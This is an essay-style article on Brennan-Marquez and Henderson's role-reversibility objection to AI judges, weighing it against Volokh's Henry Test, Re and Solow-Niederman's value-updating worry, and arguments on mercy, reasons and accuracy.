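# Stephen E. Henderson's Role-Reversibility Argument in the Legal Debate over AI Judges

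## The argument that a judge must be someone who could be judged

The role-reversibility argument is an objection, from legal and democratic theory, to letting artificial intelligence decide court cases. According to this argument, people who pass judgment on others in a democracy must be open to judgment themselves. A machine that no court could try or punish would not meet that condition, however well it decided cases. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) made this argument about criminal trials in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, and in 2023 restated it as an argument about mercy.

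Kiel Brennan-Marquez is the Wallace Stevens Professor of Law at the University of Connecticut School of Law and works on constitutional law, policing and evidence. Stephen E. Henderson holds the Judge Haskell A. Holloman Professorship at the University of Oklahoma College of Law. He earned a degree in electrical engineering at UC Davis and now writes on criminal law and technology.

The argument is against AI judges, meaning AI systems that themselves decide legal cases. Software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, or finds precedents for a human judge, is not an AI judge as long as the human still decides. But a judge who signs whatever the program recommends has in effect left the decision to the program.

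### A machine that judges better

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask readers to imagine the year 2049, when machines judge more accurately and consistently than people do. They grant this because the usual defence of human judges depends on outcomes. In that defence, people use intuition and experience to catch errors that machines miss, some of which are disastrous. An objection based only on machines' mistakes would no longer apply if the mistakes stopped. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson find the defence plausible for now but expect it to "wear thin as technology evolves".

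Henderson and his co-author call the outcome-based arguments "certainly valid today", but they want to know what should happen if those arguments fail. Frank Pasquale quotes the phrase in his May 2019 review of a draft of the article for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars write about recent work they admire.

Given the stipulation, neither a study showing that a program sentences more evenly than judges do nor a scandal over a biased program affects the argument, which is about who may rightly decide. The authors concede, however, that a gain in accuracy may outweigh role-reversibility.

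### Trading places

Role-reversibility is the condition that, but for contingent events, the judge and the person judged could have been in each other's place. A king who hears cases and answers to no court fails this condition because he could never be a defendant. A caste system that reserves judging for the well-born fails it because a low-born defendant could never have been a judge, even if the well-born sometimes stand trial too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson compare AI judges with monarchs and castes, and an AI judge fails in both ways. The comparison also explains why they think good decisions cannot make up for this failure. A wise king might decide more cases correctly than an elected magistrate would, but he still could not be judged himself.

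Brennan-Marquez and Henderson describe the attitude that goes with the condition as "there but for the grace of god", the thought of someone who sees another person in trouble and recognises how much luck accounts for the difference. That a judge "could" be judged has to mean roughly that the same law binds judge and defendant, and that only the course of their lives, not the kind of being either is, gave them those roles. It cannot mean that the reversal is likely, since an appeal court judge is very unlikely ever to face a charge of street robbery. A human judge passes this test fairly easily, at least on paper, but today's software fails it because no turn of events would have put it on trial.

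Brennan-Marquez and Henderson draw on two versions of a long-standing idea in political philosophy, that of exchanging places. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), tests a principle by generic reasons, the reasons anyone in a given position would have for objecting to it.

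Rawls and Scanlon use an imagined exchange of places to choose principles. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson extend the idea from making rules to applying them, and they also require that the judge actually be someone who could be judged under the law. This added requirement matters a great deal for AI judges, because a program could presumably compare how a sentence looks from each person's position, and might do so more thoroughly than a tired magistrate. If judging required only this imaginative exercise, nothing in Rawls or Scanlon would count against an AI judge. The argument therefore needs a further premise to explain why the judge's real position matters.

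That premise is democratic self-authorship, the idea that citizens can regard laws and judgments as constraints they have placed on themselves. Brennan-Marquez had used the phrase before, in the title of a 2014 article with Paul Kahn, *Statutes and Democratic Self-Authorship*, listed in his curriculum vitae (Brennan-Marquez, 2025). According to the draft that Jotwell quotes, the judge ought to be able to say that the decision applies limits "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that somebody else happens to be subject to them this time. The defendant ought to be able to say that the process is "one that we exercise ourselves", and that somebody else happens to be running it.

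Neither statement is true if the judge is an AI. The AI is not among the "we" who answer to the criminal law, and citizens no longer exercise the process but wait for its results, as people once waited on an oracle. The oracle is the draft's own image for what democracy should avoid.

### If people write the rules, why not let machines apply them?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson themselves raise the objection that citizens elect legislators, legislators write the rules, and a machine that applies those rules faithfully would seem to leave self-rule intact. They cite earlier work by Cary Coglianese for this objection. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) goes on to argue that government agencies using machine learning responsibly might serve democratic accountability better than agencies do today.

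The two authors reply that if the people's authorisation is enough to make a machine's verdict their own, it should also be enough to make a machine's statute their own. But hardly anyone would call it self-government if voters approved a single instruction, such as telling a program to enact whatever laws best serve the public, and then took no further part in lawmaking.

This argument works against someone who thinks self-rule requires only authorisation. It works less well against a more careful opponent, who can say that self-rule lies in choosing what the rules contain. A town that votes for a speed limit and installs a camera to enforce it has kept the decision that matters, and it can vote for a different limit next year. If the town had used an automated system to set the limit, it would have given that decision away. So someone can accept delegating the application of rules and still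 have a principled reason not to delegate the making of them.

The careful opponent faces a difficulty because much of the law is very different from a speed limit. Statutes require courts to decide whether a driver was reckless or whether a householder used reasonable force, and then to choose a sentence from a range that may span many years. Whoever answers such questions settles part of what the rule means, and an AI judge that answered them for a whole country would quickly settle a large part of it. To that extent, the reply is right that handing over application hands over some rule-making. The legislature would still keep some control, since it could amend the statute if it disliked the pattern of decisions, as it can with human courts. The reply seems fairly strong for a contested manslaughter charge but has almost no force for parking fines.

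The comparison with monarchs and castes is easier to challenge than the reply. People object to monarchy and caste largely because they place some people above others. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) start from the same concern with human domination and hierarchy, and conclude that it favours automation because automated systems remove the need for officials to exercise discretion over citizens. On their view, a defendant before an AI judge is not subject to another person's power. An AI judge is beyond punishment, as a king is, but the main objection to monarchy may not apply to it.

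Pasquale's review in Jotwell offers the beginnings of an answer. He writes that someone facing an automated judge might wonder who programmed it and what they were paid, and he observes that authoritarian legal systems are among the most enthusiastic about computational judgments of guilt. The hierarchy may have shifted to the people who build and configure the machine. That worry is serious, but it concerns people whom a court can try like anyone else. A state could partly address it by holding them to the same law as everyone else, while keeping the AI judge.

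### The criminal jury

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their model case. The law leaves a great deal open in criminal trials, and it does its most serious harm to people there. Jurors are ordinary citizens who sit on one case and then go home. Role-reversibility holds in both directions here, about as literally as it ever does, since a juror could be a defendant next year and the defendant could have been called for jury duty instead.

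The authors argue in the draft that jurors respond to the act of judging "as humans, not as officials". They allow that jurors may also have a better sense of right and wrong than officials, but their case does not depend on it. Even when a jury returns exactly the verdict a judge would have reached, the trial makes the legal system recognise "judgment's human toll" and becomes a democratic act. This argument again applies the 2049 stipulation, since the jury keeps its value when it changes no outcome.

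This is a claim about what justifies the jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that role-reversibility was not the historical impetus behind jury trials, "at least, not in any strong sense", but argue that it explains some of the institution's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it. Evidence that medieval English kings used juries to extract information from the neighbours would therefore not refute them. But their position also means that the jury's long survival lends the principle little support. Institutions often last for reasons unrelated to their best justification, and other justifications fit the same features. For example, using laypeople for a single case also guards against officials who are corrupt or afraid of the government, which has nothing to do with trading places.

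Another difficulty is that the model case supports lay juries most strongly and professional judges only indirectly. If the value lies in responding as a human and not as an official, a career judge provides less of it than a juror does, and the case against replacing that judge with a machine is weaker.

Sonali Chakravarti of Wesleyan University makes a related argument for general readers in *AI is showing up in court cases*. She begins with *Mercy*, a film released in January 2026 in which an AI judge in Los Angeles weighs the evidence against a defendant and can execute him within ninety minutes. She argues that only a human jury can grapple with the moral weight of assessing guilt. Grappling is something a juror does, well or badly, whereas role-reversibility in its 2019 form is mostly a fact about the juror's position as someone who could also be judged, and would be just as true of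 a juror who paid no attention to the evidence.

### Robo-judges and robo-defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept that a machine could qualify as a judge if it could itself be judged. They expect courts to be ready for machines as jurors and judges once the law "incorporates robo-defendants". They think their principle therefore doesn't favour humans as such, since it depends on the relation between judge and judged. An artificial being that could stand trial would qualify, while a human sovereign whom no court could try would not.

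It is hard to say what makes something a defendant. Companies feel nothing, yet they already stand trial and pay fines, and a legislature could make AI systems liable to fines or deletion by statute. If formal liability were enough, that statute would satisfy the condition without making anyone's self-rule more secure. The statute might even make self-rule less secure. Pasquale cites a warning by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields", which deflect blame from the business that deployed them.

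In his Jotwell review, Pasquale therefore reads the condition much more strictly. He objects that a robotic judge cannot experience punishment as a human being would. Engineers may program a robot to look remorseful on its way to jail, or to frown when someone seizes its assets, but these are simulations of emotion. He argues that litigants are owed a hearing before someone who can grasp "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison, or the need that follows the loss of benefits. Few human judges have been to prison, so he must mean that a judge needs the capacity for such experience rather than the experience itself.

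This reading restores the purpose of liability, since a penalty that makes no difference to the one who suffers it is hardly a penalty. It also fits the 2019 article's wording, which says that decision-makers should be susceptible to the "impact" of decisions. But it makes the argument depend on whether machines can have experiences, a question that democratic theory cannot answer. It is also hard to reconcile with the article's neutrality between humans and machines. Pasquale holds that emotional response is embodied, and the more weight a test gives to humanlike bodily feeling, the closer it comes to a test for being human.

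The capacity to suffer can't be enough either. A dog suffers when someone locks it up, but that doesn't qualify it to serve on a jury. The argument seems to require both that the judge belong to the community that answers to the law and that the law's penalties matter to the judge. Even then, it is unclear whom a robo-defendant would be fit to judge. Suppose courts could delete an AI system for fraud, and the system dreaded deletion. It could say "there but for the grace of God" of another AI system accused of fraud. It is much less obvious that it could say so of a man facing ten years in prison for a drunken assault, because it could not have faced the same temptation or sentence. The robo-defendant condition may therefore allow machines to judge other machines well before it allows them to judge people.

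### From democratic form to mercy

The 2019 argument already had two strands. The first, on which it mainly relied, was the formal claim that a judgment counts as self-rule only if judge and judged could have traded places, and that this has value even if it improves nothing. The second concerned the judge's state of mind. In the draft, role-reversibility is necessary for decision-makers "to take the process seriously" and to respect its gravity for the people it affects. A machine with no stake in the law might lack that seriousness, but a bored human might too.

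Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), focuses on what judges do. They still describe their reason for keeping some judgment in human hands as "deontic", meaning that it concerns what is right regardless of results, and they hold to it even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". They think the spread of generative AI through medicine, finance and law has made it urgent to strengthen this claim, and they do so by drawing on a tradition of thought about criminal justice that runs from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. They conclude that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, and that mercy is both central to a humane legal system and impossible, even in principle, to automate.

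Mercy here means leniency that the person judged does not deserve and that legal rules do not require. It differs from equity, which softens a general penalty when the facts of a particular case make it too harsh. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, distinguishes the two by whether the defendant owes society a debt, since without one there is nothing to forgive. A machine might do well at equity if it had enough facts about the case.

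The definition suggests why it could not do the same with mercy. If a programmer writes down the conditions under which an AI judge will show leniency, those conditions work as a rule. Anyone who meets them can claim leniency, so it is no longer a gift. The criminal law theorist Dan Markel, whom Hessick (2026) quotes, reasoned similarly and concluded against mercy. He argued that leniency based on the offender's choices or the gravity of the crime belongs to justice, and that it is hard to see how sparing only some offenders for other reasons fits with equal liberty under law.

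This reasoning applies only to machines that follow stated rules. A modern AI system learns patterns that nobody wrote down, and it could let off an occasional defendant for no reason anyone can state. A lottery could do the same, but most people would not call it merciful, even though it follows no such rules, because nobody in it forgives anybody. The claim that mercy is impossible to automate "in principle" thus seems to rest on a view of who can forgive, which brings back the old requirement that the judge share the defendant's vulnerability. Not everyone treats mercy as a single thing. *The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy*, a book chapter, distinguishes "justice" mercy from "pure" mercy and makes a preliminary attempt to build mercy into sentencing algorithms.

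Role-reversibility and mercy are also less closely linked than they first appear. Seneca wrote his treatise on mercy for the emperor Nero, who had no judge above him, and the royal pardon was for centuries the standard legal form of mercy. The 2019 argument ruled out such rulers as judges. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez claim only that role-reversibility "facilitates" mercy, which allows for merciful emperors, but it also means that arguments from mercy and from democratic equality can support different judges.

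The new version offers an answer to critics such as Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), who argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a formal ideal in the service of substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. If the 2023 claim is right, mercy is a substantive end that AI judges could not achieve. But the argument now depends on human judges actually showing mercy. A court that never spared anyone could still satisfy the formal condition of 2019, but the 2023 argument could not be used to defend it.

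Brennan-Marquez has kept working on the theme. He lists a 2025 chapter, *Mercy and Automation*, and a work in progress, *Merciless Machines*. On 11 February 2026 he lectured on the subject to mark his investiture in the Wallace Stevens chair. According to the summary in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, he considered how humans and machines should share responsibility in law, and allowed that machines may help produce more consistent or more just outcomes. Mercy, in the summary's words, "will be far harder to automate". This is weaker than "impossible, even in principle", though the softer wording may be the law school's and not his. If mercy is only harder to automate, how much harder depends on the particular machine, and the 2049 stipulation had excluded questions of that kind.

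## Other accounts of when an AI judge would be acceptable

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson set aside the question of how well a machine decides cases, which is nearly the only question for Eugene Volokh. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, argues that people should in principle accept a program as a judge if its opinions persuade expert readers at least as often as human judges' opinions do, and if its operators can protect it from hacking. He presents this as a thought experiment and allows that such a program may never exist.

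Volokh starts from the principle that a system should be judged by its output, not its method. He thinks a system that writes sound opinions is a good judge whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, just as a system that reliably diagnoses illness is a good diagnostician. Verdicts alone would not be enough, because people accept a human judge's unexplained rulings partly out of trust in the judge's character or oath. A program has no character to trust, so Volokh expects it to give written reasons for many more of its decisions than a human judge does.

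### The Henry Test

Volokh would measure a program's output with a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker in American folk song who raced a steam drill. In his example, the program and ten average professionals do the same ten tasks, such as translating ten passages. Ten experts grade the work without knowing which is the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average professional.

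The standard is average human performance because employers hire average people. John Henry beat the drill, but the railway could not hire a whole team of men like him. The average must come from the relevant group, so a program proposed for the Supreme Court must be compared with experienced appellate judges rather than typical trial judges.

Volokh would have graders judge legal rulings by whether they are persuasive. He avoids "correct", "fair" and "wise" because experts disagree about what these words require, and a single expert may find several results defensible. Each grader can still report whether an opinion persuaded them to agree with its result. Praising an opinion's craftsmanship doesn't count as being persuaded, since lawyers often admire arguments that don't convince them.

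An opinion can also persuade by manipulating its readers. Volokh replies that the graders would be retired judges with decades of practice in resisting skilled advocates. That is a good answer to the familiar tricks of advocacy, but a weaker one to a program that has learned what moves such readers, because the judges' practice was with human lawyers. Volokh concedes that when an opinion rests on a forecast of a rule's effects, the graders may reward a forecast that contains the same mistakes they would make. He also recognizes that AI lawyers and judges might eventually leave no retired human judges to do the grading. He suggests that scholars or activists could take over, but they would lack the courtroom experience meant to guard against manipulation.

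Findings of fact need a different test, because a witness either lied or did not. The program and several experienced judges would study recorded testimony, documents and forensic summaries from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence surfaced later. Their findings would be scored for accuracy. Volokh admits that such cases are unrepresentative, since in many real disputes nobody learns what happened.

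### From drafting opinions to deciding cases

Volokh's most controversial claim, by his own account, is that a program able to write winning briefs is already close to being a judge. It can write the most persuasive opinion for each possible outcome, then issue the one it predicts a given panel would find most persuasive. For example, if it predicts that an opinion admitting a piece of evidence would persuade 50 per cent of the panel, one excluding it 30 per cent and one admitting part of it 65 per cent, it admits part of the evidence.

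A program that works this way chooses a result because readers will accept the argument for it. Its opinion need not record how it reached the decision, and Volokh says only that an AI judge should "articulate reasons supporting the decision". He thinks much the same is true of human judges, who often cannot say with confidence why they believed one witness and not another.

He would introduce such a program gradually, first as a staff attorney that drafts opinions for a human judge to edit. If judges almost never had to revise its drafts, and it passed the Henry Test, the legal system could promote it to judge, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking every brief. He favors this last step partly because a supervising judge might bring back human prejudice. He does not think a court could take it alone, because he thinks Article III of the US Constitution, which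 governs the federal courts, is best read as requiring human judges. He wants supermajority support for changing that requirement.

In 2019 Volokh described AI legal analysis as "in its infancy". By 2026 general-purpose chatbots write long legal arguments on request, and some Chinese courts use software that drafts judgments, so the brief-writer that he feared might prove impossible exists in some form. Before making such a program a judge, he would have it and judges of the relevant court write opinions on the same cases, and have graders who do not know who wrote each opinion say which results they accept. Trial courts, appellate courts and fact-finding would each require separate results. A judge's signature on a machine's draft is not enough, because the judge knows where the draft came from and may only be saving time. A high mark in a law exam is not enough either, because it does not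 show how the program compares with sitting judges. Unless a program passes the test for a particular court, his argument gives no reason to make it a judge there.

### Merciful judgments and merciful judges

Volokh takes the human objection seriously and quotes a song about it, "The Lawyer's Waltz", which Yuliy Kim wrote in 1968 in honour of two lawyers who defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Kim reproaches the judges for failing to understand people like themselves, even though they are the same kind of people as the lawyer. This is close to the idea behind role-reversibility, since nobody could reproach a machine in quite that way.

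Volokh answers that the graders can look for anything they value, including compassion. If they find the program's decisions the most compassionate, they have what they wanted, provided that they wanted "wise or compassionate judgments rather than wise or compassionate judges". He argues similarly about emotions, since a human judge can feel the loss of liberty and a program presumably cannot. This might keep the program from ever passing the test, but if it passes, he sees no reason to mind. He points out that a program's translation of a poem can move readers even if the program feels nothing.

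Readers of a translated poem get nearly all of its value from the words. A defendant who receives mercy gets a shorter sentence and, on Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's account, forgiveness from someone who might have been in his place. The graders can assess the length of the sentence and the tone of the opinion, but neither shows whether anyone forgave him. The two sides disagree about whether that matters, so Volokh's reply works only for readers who already think that the value of mercy lies in its results.

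He concedes more on juries. He writes that jurors should be ordinary citizens, no different from those they judge, and that some see jury decisions as a source of democratic legitimacy. A legal system could therefore let criminal defendants insist on human jurors. This exception would be small, because in the American states that reported figures in 2017, juries decided fewer than 0.6 per cent of civil filings and 3 per cent of criminal ones. He also imagines an all-human "Highest Constitutional Council" for disputes over basic values, such as abortion or gun rights.

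In practice, Volokh might keep the jury, which is Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's model institution, but he would do so because people want it. He thinks they might want it less if programs proved better at finding facts. He even suggests replacing the safeguard of a unanimous jury with a vote among several independently designed programs. The decision would still not rest with a single judge, but none of those voting could ever be a defendant.

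### How AI judges could change what people want from courts

The Henry Test takes the graders' values as given. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argue that AI judges would change those values. Volokh credits a conversation with Re for helping to prompt his own essay.

Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish two ideals of adjudication. Equitable justice lets judges use moral discretion in individual cases, such as when they decide how much an offender's remorse should count. Codified justice prioritises applying rules in a standardised way over discretion. It is older than AI, and examples include the federal sentencing guidelines and the tables that officials use for disability benefits. Every legal system mixes the two ideals, and Re and Solow-Niederman see merit in each.

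On the usual view, lawmakers respond to a new technology by changing rules to keep serving the same values. Re and Solow-Niederman call this "Rule Updating" and contrast it with "Value Updating", in which the technology also changes the values. AI judges would be cheap and consistent and would at least look impartial, all virtues of codified justice. The companies selling them would have reason to advertise those virtues and publicise the failings of human judges. As people came to expect uniformity from courts, they would think less of human discretion, and demand for AI judges would grow.

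Their example is murder. In some American jurisdictions the crime requires that the killer acted with a "malignant heart", which calls for a moral judgment. Suppose AI judges handle the measurable parts of a murder case accurately and quickly. Providing a human to hear defendants argue the moral question would then start to look like an expensive distraction. A legislature could remove the difficulty by redefining murder without the moral element. The AI judge would then apply the law perfectly, because lawmakers had rewritten the law to suit it. A study of its accuracy would not show that defendants had lost an argument the law used to allow them.

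Re and Solow-Niederman expect four kinds of harm, including incomprehensibility and datafication. *Incomprehensibility* is the risk that people won't be able to follow how the legal system reaches its results. Even if an AI judge writes an explanation, they warn, nothing guarantees that it describes what the algorithm did. *Datafication* is a growing reliance on what computers can record, which they compare to a man looking for his keys only where the light is. Age and prior convictions are easier to enter in a database than sincerity and remorse. Datafication could also keep the law from changing, since human judges learn from events, grow old and retire, while a program may stay as it is.

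Re and Solow-Niederman use *disillusionment* to mean that a comparison with machines would expose the weaknesses of human judges and reduce confidence in the courts. They acknowledge that some of that confidence may be undeserved, but capable people might still avoid a profession reduced to "adjudicatory tech support". *Alienation* would follow if citizens stopped taking part. Jury service, though rarely welcome, teaches people some law and gives them a share in governing. Citizens could in theory debate the program's design instead, much as they can now comment on draft regulations, but Re and Solow-Niederman note that such procedures reach few people.

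Volokh partly answers the worry that AI judges would freeze the law. He suggests rerunning the Henry Test about every three years and replacing the program if a better one wins. Graders would serve long, staggered terms so that the court does not follow every change in public mood. This would keep the program aligned with its graders' values, but it would not help if those values had drifted, and the murder example shows how that might happen.

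The forecast is plausible, but Re and Solow-Niederman support it with mechanisms and examples, not measurements. History also suggests that a move toward codified justice can reverse. The US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, after they had bound judges for nearly two decades. Re and Solow-Niederman themselves observe that people often rush to adopt perfect enforcement and then rediscover the value of imperfect enforcement.

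They consider four remedies and find drawbacks in each:

- Courts could experiment in low-stakes cases, with the litigants' consent and a date on which the trial ends. Even so, trial and error is hard to defend when someone's liberty is at stake.
- Programmers could build equity into the software. People would first have to agree on what equity requires, and the pressure towards codified justice would continue anyway.
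- Courts could divide the labour, for instance by keeping AI judges out of criminal cases, or by letting a program find some facts while a human applies the law to them. This gives up some of the savings that made AI attractive.
- Governments could shape the market, by buying only from non-profit developers, producing a public program of their own or giving independent ethicists a permanent say in what courts adopt.

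Re and Solow-Niederman think government involvement in the market is the most promising single response, though they would combine it with the others. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* mentions another division of labour, in which AI systems decide minor cases and the losing party can appeal to a human. A Jotwell review of Re and Solow-Niederman's article points out that football already divides the work in a similar way. Video evidence generally settles whether a goal counts, but it is only advisory for penalties and sendings-off, where fairness matters as well as the rule. The reviewer thinks that even this advisory role may shift refereeing towards codified justice.

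### Reasons, dignity and attention

Other writers agree with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson that good results are not enough, but for different reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) challenges the Henry Test most directly, arguing in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI judge's rulings would lack a normative rationale even if they matched a human judge's word for word.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that a judge in any desirable legal system must reach the right outcome for the right reasons, and that an AI system that works by correlation cannot do so. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts exactly what a human judge would write by analysing patterns in existing texts. It announces that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster can truthfully answer only that certain strings of characters tend to follow others. That answer explains the ruling but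 does not justify it. The same would be true if a human judge said that she ruled against Tom because she had missed lunch.

Volokh would point to the reasons in the written opinion, which Tom can read and contest. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would have to answer that those reasons did not produce the ruling. His argument is therefore strongest against Volokh's two-step design, in which the program selects the result by its persuasiveness. The argument may not cover every AI system. If a program's ruling changed whenever someone exposed a flaw in its stated legal reasons, those reasons would seem to help produce the ruling, even if the underlying computation was statistical.

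In *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), Fordham law professor Courtney Cox doubts that human judges meet the standard either. She starts from normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do even when the facts are known. Suppose a judge is 60 per cent confident that a long sentence is right, but thinks it would be a terrible wrong if she is mistaken. She might sensibly choose a shorter one, then write an opinion that never mentions how she weighed those odds. Cox argues that, for reasons like this, honest, rational judges often give incomplete explanations.

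But she also uses normative uncertainty to challenge arguments that people are owed only the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. These arguments assume that designers know what "better" means, or can pick an answer and build it in. Designers who pick one answer ignore how much is at stake if it is wrong. Volokh leaves the definition of "better" to the graders, but they may be uncertain too, and a vote for the more persuasive opinion does not record how uncertain they were.

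Ebrahimi Afrouzi cites Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's 2019 article as sharing his intuition that AI should not replace human judges even if nobody could tell their decisions apart. But a king who reasons well would pass Ebrahimi Afrouzi's test, because he can give Tom a proper justification, and fail Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's, because no court can try him. Cox and Volokh both cite an earlier article, by Brennan-Marquez alone, on why the state should have to explain its grounds for a search. That argument does not depend on role-reversibility.

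In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons (2026) distinguish the dignity that every human being has, which no technology can reduce, from the social dignity of a role. Judges earn this social dignity largely by giving reasons for their decisions, and they may lose it if they rely on opaque software or let their critical thinking weaken. Tamez and Symons therefore want AI to assist judges, not replace them. They defend the special status of officials, whereas Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) valued jurors for responding as human beings and not as officials.

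Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (*Minds and Machines*), comes closer to the later argument about mercy. She draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who held that seeing another person justly takes continual effort. Van Grunsven argues that modern law, at its best, helps people make that effort, and that AI adjudication threatens to disrupt this role by treating people as fixed and quantifiable. She does not claim that human judges already see people justly, and much of her article describes how people misperceive those who are autistic, disabled or Black. Her argument depends on the possibility that people can learn to see others better, and she allows that well-designed AI might sometimes help.

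### One sentence before three critics

Suppose a man has pleaded guilty to burglary and faces two to six years in prison. The judge is a program that has won a Henry Test against experienced sentencing judges, and the graders found its opinions the most persuasive and the most compassionate. It sentences him to two years.

Volokh thinks the contest settles the main question. In his view, if the constitution permits AI judges and the program is secure, the man has received a judgment at least as good as he could have expected from a person. Volokh would change his mind if human judges won a later contest. He also accepts that if people refuse to recognise AI judges as legitimate, that may be reason enough not to use them, even if the refusal is irrational.

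Re and Solow-Niederman would ask how sentencing changes over the following decade. The graders learned their idea of a good sentence from human courts. After thousands of automated sentences, legislators might stop asking judges to consider remorse, and new graders might stop looking for it. The program would then win again by a standard it had helped create. A human role in sentencing might reduce this risk, and so might public control over the program's development.

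Suppose instead that two years is the right sentence and the law still values remorse. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would still object that the man's judge could never have been a defendant in his place. They allow that greater accuracy might outweigh this objection, but no Henry Test result could answer it, because the test hides from the graders who the judge was.

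## Objections from accuracy, consistency, bias and equality

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson allow that a gain in accuracy may outweigh role-reversibility, but they offer no rate of exchange.

### What twenty wrongful convictions would buy

Suppose, as a made-up example, that juries convict an innocent person in 3 trials out of 100 and a machine does so in 1. Over 1,000 trials, juries would convict 30 innocent people and the machine 10, so a country that keeps its juries would accept 20 more wrongful convictions. If each of those 20 people served five years, innocent people would spend an extra 100 years in prison, or about five weeks per trial.

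The difference looks larger to an innocent defendant. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 defendants are innocent. Each then has a 30 per cent chance of being convicted by a jury and a 10 per cent chance of being convicted by the machine. Most would ask for the machine, and it would be hard to persuade them that a jury's verdict, as an act of self-rule, was worth the extra risk.

To justify the 20 convictions, role-reversibility must be worth a great deal to everyone else. That is awkward for an argument that draws on Scanlon, who compares individuals' objections and does not add up small benefits to many people. The innocent prisoner's objection to juries seems stronger than anyone's objection to living under machine verdicts. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that nobody knows in advance who will be wrongly convicted, so each citizen should weigh a small risk against a lifelong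 interest in self-rule. But the risk is greater for people in heavily policed neighbourhoods, who are more likely to face trial.

The two authors compare role-reversibility with the right to counsel. American courts do treat that right as more than a means to accurate verdicts. If a trial court wrongly denies a defendant any lawyer, an appeal court will overturn the conviction without asking whether a lawyer would have changed the result. The analogy supports the idea that a procedure can matter apart from its results, but it does little to show how much accuracy is worth giving up for one. Lawyers usually make wrongful convictions less likely, so the right to have one rarely harms innocent people. The right also has limits. Since 1979 the US Supreme Court has allowed states to refuse a free lawyer to a poor defendant who receives only a fine.

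A defendant can also waive the right to counsel. If role-reversibility worked the same way, an innocent defendant could choose an AI judge. Defenders of role-reversibility would probably resist this, because they think its value belongs to citizens in general and not only to the accused. Federal law already treats juries similarly, since a defendant who wants to be tried by a judge alone needs the prosecution's consent.

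A better reply is that a legal system could have both. Suppose a conviction required the jury and the machine to agree on guilt. On the invented figures, this system would convict at most 10 innocent people in 1,000 trials, because it could not convict anyone the machine would acquit. Jurors would still have to find every convicted person guilty. More guilty people would go free, which is a real drawback. The machine would also be partly an AI judge, since it could acquit by itself, but a defendant it acquitted would have little reason to complain that the machine could never stand trial. If such a system is workable, the accuracy objection weakens the case for juries that decide alone much more than the case for role-reversibility.

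### How anyone would know

The example assumes that someone can count the wrong verdicts. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, asks how a machine could be shown to be more accurate than a human judge, and begins with baseball. Human umpires miscall about 8 per cent of balls and strikes, and even people who dislike the automated system admit that it does better. But the strike zone in the rulebook has never quite matched the one used in play. A pitch that only clips the bottom front edge of the zone is arguably a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. The machine can be called more accurate only once people agree on which zone it should enforce.

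Courts have no radar to check decisions against, so Hasday looks for substitutes. One is to see whether a program matches the decisions of appeal judges more often than human judges do. Another relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that if people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. When each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 75 per cent. A program that could reproduce the majority view of many qualified judges would therefore be more accurate than a single judge. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25 per cent of the time, and the program would copy the majority's mistakes.

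A sentencing study has a related weakness. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct one. All the models it tested came closer to that average than the judges did, and it infers that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately. This doesn't follow. If three judges impose two, four and six years for the same crime and a program imposes five, the program is one year from the average, while the judges are on average sixteen months from it. But if the right sentence was two years, the program is wrong by three years and the judges by an average of two. The study does support the claim that the models' sentences were more typical than the judges', which matters to anyone who thinks like cases should be treated alike.

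### One law for everyone, or one model

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025), Jack Kieffaber makes the case for consistency in its purest form. He imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model, Judge.AI, applies them. A citizen can type in something he plans to do, and Judge.AI will tell him exactly how it would rule if the state prosecuted him for it. There are no other judges and no lawyers. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute rather than its supposed purpose, must regard this as a utopia because predictability is their only real aim. In his view, anyone who objects on moral grounds is a "moralist" and owes the world a complete account of the objective good.

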